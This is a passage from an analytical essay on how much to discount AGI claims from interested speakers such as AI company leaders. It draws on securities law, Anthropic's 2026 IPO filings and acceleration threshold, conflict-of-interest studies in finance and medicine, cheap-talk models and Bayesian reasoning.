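Speakers also risk being sued by investors, and that risk depends a great deal on how and where they make a claim. The main US rule against investment fraud, Rule 10b-5, prohibits materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. An investor who sues must show, among other things, that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that the statement caused her loss.

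A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter. A 10 per cent chance of AGI could be material to an AI company's investors because the consequences would be so large.

Judges usually dismiss lawsuits over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "AGI has arrived" would probably count as puffery without a definition of AGI. An investor would struggle to prove it false because researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. Brockman's "I think we're there" carries even less legal risk because he presented it as an opinion.

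Huang has faced much more legal trouble over something measurable. Shareholders sued him and Nvidia over statements about how much of the company's revenue came from people mining cryptocurrency, and in December 2024 the Supreme Court let the case continue. Nvidia denies misleading anyone, and the Court's decision was not a finding of fraud. But a court can check statements about revenue against sales records, and it can't check claims about AGI in the same way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, also acted on claims that could be checked when it penalised two investment advisers in March 2024 for saying they used AI in ways that they did not.

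Legal risk gives a cautious executive a reason to be vague. "Welcome to the AGI era" is legally safer than "Astra does 90 per cent of an accountant's tasks better than the median accountant", although the second claim is far more informative. This may be one reason so few people who say AGI has arrived define it, though carelessness and the demands of a launch event would explain it just as well.

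Forecasts have additional protection under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements by companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. Investors can't win a private lawsuit over such a forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. The protection doesn't cover claims about the present or stop the SEC from bringing its own case.

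The safe harbour also excludes initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. The company can still argue in court that its warnings were clear enough to make a forecast harmless. But it also faces a stricter rule under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets people who buy the shares sue the company over a material falsehood or omission in its registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

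In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company isn't liable for an honest opinion in a registration statement just because the opinion turns out to be wrong. But the company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, or if it leaves out facts about the opinion's basis and the omission would mislead a reasonable investor.

| Statement | Setting | Could a court test it? | Does the forecast safe harbour apply? |
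|---|---|---|---|
| Huang: "AGI has arrived" | Social media post by the head of a listed company | Hardly, without a definition | No, because it is about the present |
| Brockman: "I think we're there" | Product launch by a private company | Hardly, beyond whether he believed it | No, for the same reason |
| Anthropic: its acceleration threshold is met | Prospectus for a first sale of shares | Partly, because a written policy defines the threshold | No, because of the exclusion for such sales |
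| A forecast by Anthropic after its flotation | Company results, for example | Yes, once the date has passed | Yes, with proper warnings |

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business, so it considers his public image commercially important. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section ran to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. But Meta went public in 2012, and the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, so some of the length may reflect newer habits among lawyers.

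A company that warns investors about a danger in its prospectus is harder to sue if the danger materialises, so lawyers have every reason to include even remote ones. The extinction warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. It is also weak evidence for the claim, sometimes made by critics, that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful.

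Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated the danger of AI in its filing. By his reading, it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones and tried to sound like a normal company. Mills calls the same warnings some of the most extreme in the history of such filings. Both could be right, because Mills compares the filing with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with his own beliefs about AI.

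The State of AI points out that Anthropic faced legal risks however it described the danger. If it used its own staff's terms, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers and hostile politicians an official admission that its main product might be catastrophically dangerous. If it used milder terms, they could quote one of its senior alignment researchers, who had publicly gone further. A company in that position may choose its words mainly for how they would sound in court.

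### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's most important statement about the pace of AI concerned a threshold in its own safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic thinks is not close. The second is a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that its models make two years' worth of normal progress in one. The doubling counts only if AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling.

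Anthropic gave investors three versions of its position in 15 days:

- **26 October:** it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **10 November:** it announced that it had met the threshold. It relied on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

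In a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before the last version, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. METR's estimate of the observed pace, about 1.9 times the old rate, was also just short of a doubling. Whether the threshold was met could therefore depend on whether the policy counted expectations.

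They are worth counting because test scores show how fast research was going when a company developed its latest models, not how fast it is going now. A company that waited for its scores to prove that research had doubled in speed might build the next model before it took precautions.

Anthropic's interests were again mixed. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it would lose to its rivals if this failed. Investors who accepted that plan would welcome news that the threshold had been met. But meeting it also commits Anthropic to extra work. Under the policy, the company plans to record critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and models, and assess alignment more systematically. The news could also encourage governments to intervene. Anthropic limited some of these drawbacks by separating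 its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold nine days before its shares began trading, but the timing is weak evidence that it wanted to excite buyers. Once it had decided that it had met the threshold, leaving this out of the prospectus could have exposed the company to lawsuits. METR had also published its assessment five days earlier, so investors already knew that the question was open. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which is odd if the aim was to excite buyers.

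The August risk report is the closest this debate has to a private document that differs from a public claim. The public version made the acceleration sound smaller than the private figures did, which is the opposite of the hype people usually suspect. The reason may have been caution, a wish to avoid triggering the threshold, or a failure to see how readers would take it, and it's impossible to tell which from the figures alone.

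Anthropic's wording in November also fits the law on opinions closely. It explained that it relied on expectations, which gave investors the general basis for its judgement, as *Omnicare* encourages companies to do. It did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic redacted from its assessment. If progress slows and the shares fall, buyers could sue, and their lawyers could demand those forecasts if a judge let the case proceed.

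## How much an interested speaker's claim should count

Discounting claims from people with a stake in AGI makes more sense than ignoring them, which would leave almost nobody to listen to, or taking them all at their word, which would reward whoever exaggerates most. Studies in finance and medicine offer some guidance on how large the discount should be, because they have compared how people with and without a stake judge the same kinds of things.

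### What interests did to share analysts and drug trials

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter manages the sale for a fee. The same bank usually employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the first year after the companies went public, underwriters' own analysts made 112 new "buy" recommendations and analysts at other banks made 102. Michaely and Womack compared each recommended share with shares in companies of similar size.

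A year after the recommendations, the shares that underwriters' analysts had recommended were 5.3 percentage points behind comparable shares, while those that other analysts had recommended were 13.1 points ahead. In the 30 trading days before an underwriter's analyst recommended a share, it had typically lagged the market slightly, as if the analyst had stepped in because the client needed help. Shares that other analysts recommended had typically been rising.

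An underwriter studies a company closely before selling its shares, so its analysts probably know more about the company than outsiders do. Their recommendations still did worse than outsiders' recommendations, which suggests that their interest outweighed their knowledge. These analysts were not simply less skilled, since 12 of the 14 leading banks made better recommendations about companies that other banks had underwritten than about their own clients.

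The analysts may have sincerely believed the shares were a bargain, since a company tends to hire the bank whose analysts think most highly of it. Michaely and Womack couldn't rule this out, so they asked people who worked in finance whether this or a deliberate conflict of interest was the more convincing explanation. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. These answers are only opinions, and the difference hardly matters to an investor, who loses just as much money from an honest mistake. Similarly, a mistaken AGI forecast from an AI company leader misleads people just as much if the leader sincerely believes it.

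Investors discounted the underwriters' advice, but too little, judging by how the shares later performed. Share prices rose by 2.7 per cent around an underwriter's recommendation and by 4.4 per cent around anyone else's. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, looked at a wider set of conflicts, including pressure to win new clients, and concluded that investors were generally not misled by them. The evidence that interests affect what analysts say is therefore stronger than the evidence that they mislead investors.

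In medicine, the evidence covers far more cases. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded studies were 27 per cent more likely than the others to find that the sponsor's product worked. For example, if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of industry-funded ones would.

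The usual signs of poor method didn't explain the gap. Industry-funded studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the bias apparently entered when researchers summarized their findings. Readers of an AI company's launch announcement have a similar reason to look at the scores before the summary.

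Drug companies might also get better results because they choose to test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs that had different funders. In an example given by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker alone had funded, but in only one of three others. Across all the drugs, Oostrom found that a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial, partly because some unfavourable trials were never published.

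These effects are large enough to matter, but too small to justify dismissing every industry-funded trial. The bias in claims about AGI may be larger, because a chief executive can announce AGI without testing anything, while a drug company has to run a trial and report numbers.

### Why interested talk becomes vague

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, isn't committed to anything by it, and can't be checked on it. Most announcements of AGI come close to this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a speaker knows more than the listener but wants something different, the listener can learn less from such talk as their interests diverge.

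Suppose only a company knows how advanced its AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. An investor wants to provide funding that matches the true level, but the company wants funding for a level five points higher. If the investor believed exact figures, a company at 40 would claim to be at 45. The investor knows this, so no exact figure is credible.

Vaguer statements can still be credible. In the most informative outcome possible in the model, the company reveals only whether its level is low (0 to 13), middling (13 to 47) or high (47 to 100). The investor then provides funding at the midpoint of that range, which is about 7, 30 or 73. A company exactly on the first boundary, at 13.3, wants funding of 18.3. That is 11.7 points more than it would get by saying "low" and 11.7 less than it would get by saying "middling", so it has no reason to prefer either. Companies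 below the boundary do better by saying "low", and those just above it do better by saying "middling".

If the company wanted ten extra points instead of five, it could credibly say only whether the level was below or above 30. If it wanted 25 or more, the investor would learn nothing from what it said.

In the three-statement case, "high" covers more than half the scale because the investor allows for the company's wish to exaggerate. "We are in the AGI era" may be similarly broad. It rules out very weak AI but fits a wide range of systems.

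In the model, the investor knows exactly how far the company's interests differ from their own. Real listeners have to guess, and some don't think about it, so speakers can gain more from exaggerating than they would in the model. Speakers can also suffer if others catch them lying, which makes their statements more informative than they would be if lying had no consequences.

### Putting a number on a claim

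A listener can estimate how much to discount a speaker's claim by asking how often the speaker would make it if it were false. Suppose Carla runs an AI company that is raising money, and Imran is a researcher with little at stake. Before either speaks, a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AGI is near.

If AGI were near, Carla would say so 95 per cent of the time. If it weren't, she would still say it was 80 per cent of the time. Dividing 95 by 80 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, meaning that she is about 1.2 times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. For Imran, the figures are 80 and 20 per cent, which give a ratio of 4.

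To update, the listener turns the 10 per cent into odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies by the ratio. Imran's statement changes the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of 4 ÷ 13, about 31 per cent.

| Speaker | Statement | Likelihood ratio | Probability that AGI is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | AGI is near | 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19 | 12% |
| Carla | AGI is far off | 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25 | 3% |
| Imran | AGI is near | 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4 | 31% |
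| Imran | AGI is far off | 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 | 3% |

Carla's interest makes her usual claim very weak evidence that AGI is near, but it doesn't make the claim evidence against it. A listener who thought the chance was 10 per cent should raise it to 12 after hearing her. People who become more sceptical after every Nvidia announcement are making a mistake, unless they had expected Huang to say something stronger.

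But if Carla says that AGI is far off, she changes the listener's belief as much as Imran would. She rarely says it, and she is four times as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false.

The 80 per cent chance that Carla would say AGI was near when it wasn't, her false-alarm rate, matters much more than the 95 per cent chance that she would say so when it was. Her claim would raise the probability that AGI is near to only 12.2 per cent if the 95 were 100, but to 21 per cent if the 80 were 40. The false-alarm rate is also easier to estimate, because a speaker's past predictions are some evidence of it. Someone who keeps replacing missed deadlines with new ones, as Elon Musk has done, has a high false-alarm rate, even if one of the predictions eventually comes true.

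When many interested speakers agree, their claims together may be little more evidence than one speaker's claim. If ten people like Carla formed their views independently, their combined claims would raise the probability from 10 to 38 per cent. But people who read the same test results, compete for the same investors and listen to one another aren't independent. If all ten would always say the same thing, their combined claims would raise the probability only to 12 per cent, the same as one claim would.

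All of this applies to a claim made without evidence. If Carla publishes her test results, the listener can assess them directly and needs to trust her less, though she still chose which results to publish.

### "The AI Timelines Scam" and the replies

In 2019, before the current boom, Jessica Taylor argued in an essay called *The AI Timelines Scam* that interests distort AGI forecasts. Taylor had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. She began with an organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that they would help others build it sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

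Taylor argued that the AI field as a whole was under pressure to believe in short timelines, because predicting AGI soon attracts money and attention, while people who doubt it can expect hostility. She tried to infer attitudes in the field from critical replies that a sceptic had received on Twitter.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that Taylor had described only the pressures towards short timelines. He compared this to calling the Democratic Party a scam because demographics, family loyalty and advertising make people support it, without asking whether the same is true of Republicans. He thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about pressures towards long timelines. If so, Taylor's essay should not change readers' minds, because such an essay could be written whichever way the overall bias ran.

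Taylor replied that lawyers can argue for anything, but courts still hear one-sided cases because some turn out stronger than others. She didn't think she could have written an equally compelling essay about long timelines without lying. Another commenter answered that a reader who wants the truth still has to hear both sides.

Alexander's objection is the stronger one, because pressures towards long timelines are also easy to find. An academic risks ridicule by predicting AGI soon, and a sceptic with a newsletter has an incentive to keep sceptical readers. Taylor may still have been right that the pressures towards short timelines were greater, and the amount of money in AI has grown enormously since she wrote. But listing the pressures on one side can't show which side's are greater. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would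 at least measure the social pressure in each direction.

He also objected to the words "scam", "lie" and "dupe", and wrote a separate post, *Against Lie Inflation*, about stretching such words to cover ordinary bias. A listener therefore treats a liar and a biased person differently. A liar's leaked memo would be valuable because their private reasoning might be excellent, but someone who has deceived themselves will have the same bias in private.

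Knowing someone's motives, however fully, doesn't refute their arguments. If Anthropic's scores rose twice as fast after October 2025, they did so whether or not the company wanted to impress investors. Motives matter most when a listener has to take the speaker's word, as with the contents of a redacted report or a private impression of a new model.

Company leaders know more than their critics, as their defenders often point out, because they see models months before anyone else. But a listener benefits from that knowledge only if the leaders report it candidly. Suppose an insider always knows whether AGI is near, and always says so when it is, but also says so 75 per cent of the time when it isn't. The insider is then only 1.3 times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false. For an honest outsider who guesses right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not AGI is near,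 that ratio is 2.3, so the outsider's opinion should count for more. The underwriters' analysts may have been like this insider, well informed but not candid.

Insiders have a better forecasting record in AI than in finance, since AI company leaders have predicted recent progress more accurately than many outsiders with no shares to sell. Someone who in 2019 moved their forecast to a later date because they distrusted the industry would have been badly surprised by the progress of the next seven years.

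When Anthropic redacted METR's report in 2026, it gave much the same reason as Taylor's unnamed organisation had given for its secrecy. That reason is sensible if the evidence is strong, but it would also be a convenient excuse for hiding weak evidence, so we can infer little from the secrecy. However, METR, an outside evaluator, had seen the material, which makes Anthropic's claim much harder to dismiss as a lie nobody could disprove.

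### The calls to slow down

People usually give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest, such as Carla's rare admission that AGI is far off. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories seemed to make such a statement when they asked for limits on their own industry.

On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI developers "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the next nine hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis called the direction correct. Altman agreed that development needed pacing and said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

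Amodei, Altman and Brockman went further at the end of November, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass people, and each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

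David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were seeking rules to protect them from competition. The cost of audits and evaluators is largely fixed, so it falls hardest on small companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for example, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million.

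This is a reasonable objection to a badly drafted law. But if the rules applied only to companies training the most powerful models, most start-ups would be exempt, so the strength of the objection depends heavily on where Congress set the threshold. Sacks also has interests, as a venture capitalist and as an adviser to an administration that has resisted strict regulation. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval of models.

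The calls could have served the companies in other ways. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its leader asked everyone to slow down. Berkowitz suggests that accepting some limits might have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

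The calls also carried risks for the companies, because they invited government control over the companies' main product and gave plaintiffs and politicians material to quote. By October, Washington was already losing patience with AI leaders, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

The charge of regulatory capture is in effect a claim that leaders would often call for a slowdown even if AGI were not near. Suppose a listener starts with a 10 per cent probability that AGI is near, and that leaders would call for a slowdown 30 per cent of the time if it were. If they would do so only 10 per cent of the time otherwise, their calls should raise the listener's probability to 25 per cent. If capture is so attractive that they would do so 25 per cent of the time anyway, the probability should rise only to about 12 per cent. The truth is probably between these two cases, since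 the calls had both real drawbacks and obvious benefits for the leaders.

The four leaders' agreement should not count as four separate pieces of evidence, because three of them were responding to Amodei within hours. Self-interest is also too easy an explanation for each leader's position, because it can fit whatever anyone says. If the leading company asks for a slowdown, it can be said to want to keep its lead, and if a company further behind agrees, it can be said to want time to catch up.

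A call to slow down from Jensen Huang would be much stronger evidence. Nvidia sells chips to all the laboratories, so it would gain little from rules that protected a few of them and would lose sales if the laboratories trained fewer models. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Huang and Amodei have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI.

On the night of the first calls, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, to test their sincerity. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season manoeuvre.

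Anthropic partly met the challenge. VandeHei and Allen report that it pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) devotes a section to the company's voluntary steps. According to Parekh, one was a 14-day version of the wait Amodei wanted the law to impose, less than a quarter of the shortest wait in Amodei's proposal. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) complains that Amodei, though very concerned, was not concerned enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares.

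A sincere company could fail Sacks's test. A laboratory that stops alone loses customers and influence while its rivals carry on, so the danger hardly falls. Someone can refuse to slow down alone and still vote for a law that slows everyone without contradicting themselves, much as a person who wants higher taxes may not send extra money to the government. Amodei added that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore fairly good evidence that its leaders are worried, and the fact that it did no more is only weak evidence against this.

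The leaders' calls are better evidence that they expect fast and dangerous progress than that any present system is AGI. Amodei, for example, wrote that AI agents might take over the internet within as little as six months, which doesn't require AI to match people at every kind of work.

### Checks that a listener can make

Few listeners can estimate how often a chief executive would say something false, but they can check several things that affect it. The easiest to check is whether the speaker has stated a definition, preferably before seeing the result. Medical researchers do something similar when they preregister a trial, publicly recording their plans before it starts. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found that trials that weren't preregistered had a suspicious jump in results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance.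 A company that defines AGI after seeing its new model's scores has the same freedom to choose a convenient threshold. Forrester's verdict on Astra avoids this problem because its criteria were set beforehand.

A claim should also count for more when outsiders can examine the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. ARC Prize's own tests of Astra made that part of OpenAI's case hard to fake, and METR's access provided a similar check on Anthropic's claim of faster progress. A speaker can still leave out results, so a listener should look for missing ones, such as Astra's GDPval score.

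Openness alone doesn't remove bias, because publishing a study's protocol helps only if someone compares it with what the researchers did. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 90 per cent of those with a full public protocol and 84 per cent of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

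Bets are useful if they pay out on events rather than on what other people believe. An investor who buys shares in an AI company and sells them a month later can profit from a false claim that AGI is near, as long as the buyers believe it. Marcus and Brundage's bet depends on what AI can do by the end of 2027, so neither can win by persuading the public. The stake must also be large enough that the bettor would mind losing it, and Marcus's $2,000 probably isn't.

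A claim is also more credible if a company makes it consistently to investors, customers, regulators and staff, because each audience gives the company a reason to distort the truth in a different direction. In late November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this in his second essay. The employees' concerns make it harder to believe that the public warnings were invented for Congress, although people who work together may share the same mistaken view.

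Huang's statements in March were less consistent. He said that AGI had been achieved, but also that AI agents couldn't build Nvidia. A customer who heard only the first statement would have had a very different idea of what AI could do from a shareholder who heard only the second.

Finally, a listener can look for actions that require the speaker to give something up. Economists call the extreme case "burning money". *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that people can convey more when they can visibly give something up as well as talk. The sacrifice has to be one that a person who didn't believe the claim would be unwilling to make. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI easily meets that standard. A speech about safety doesn't, and a six-week delay in training falls somewhere in between.

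When a speaker gives something up to act on a claim, that is evidence that they believe it. This evidence is much more useful to a listener who suspects the speaker of lying than to one who worries that the speaker is honestly wrong. Even if the underwriters' analysts had bought the shares they recommended with their own money, the shares would still have done badly.
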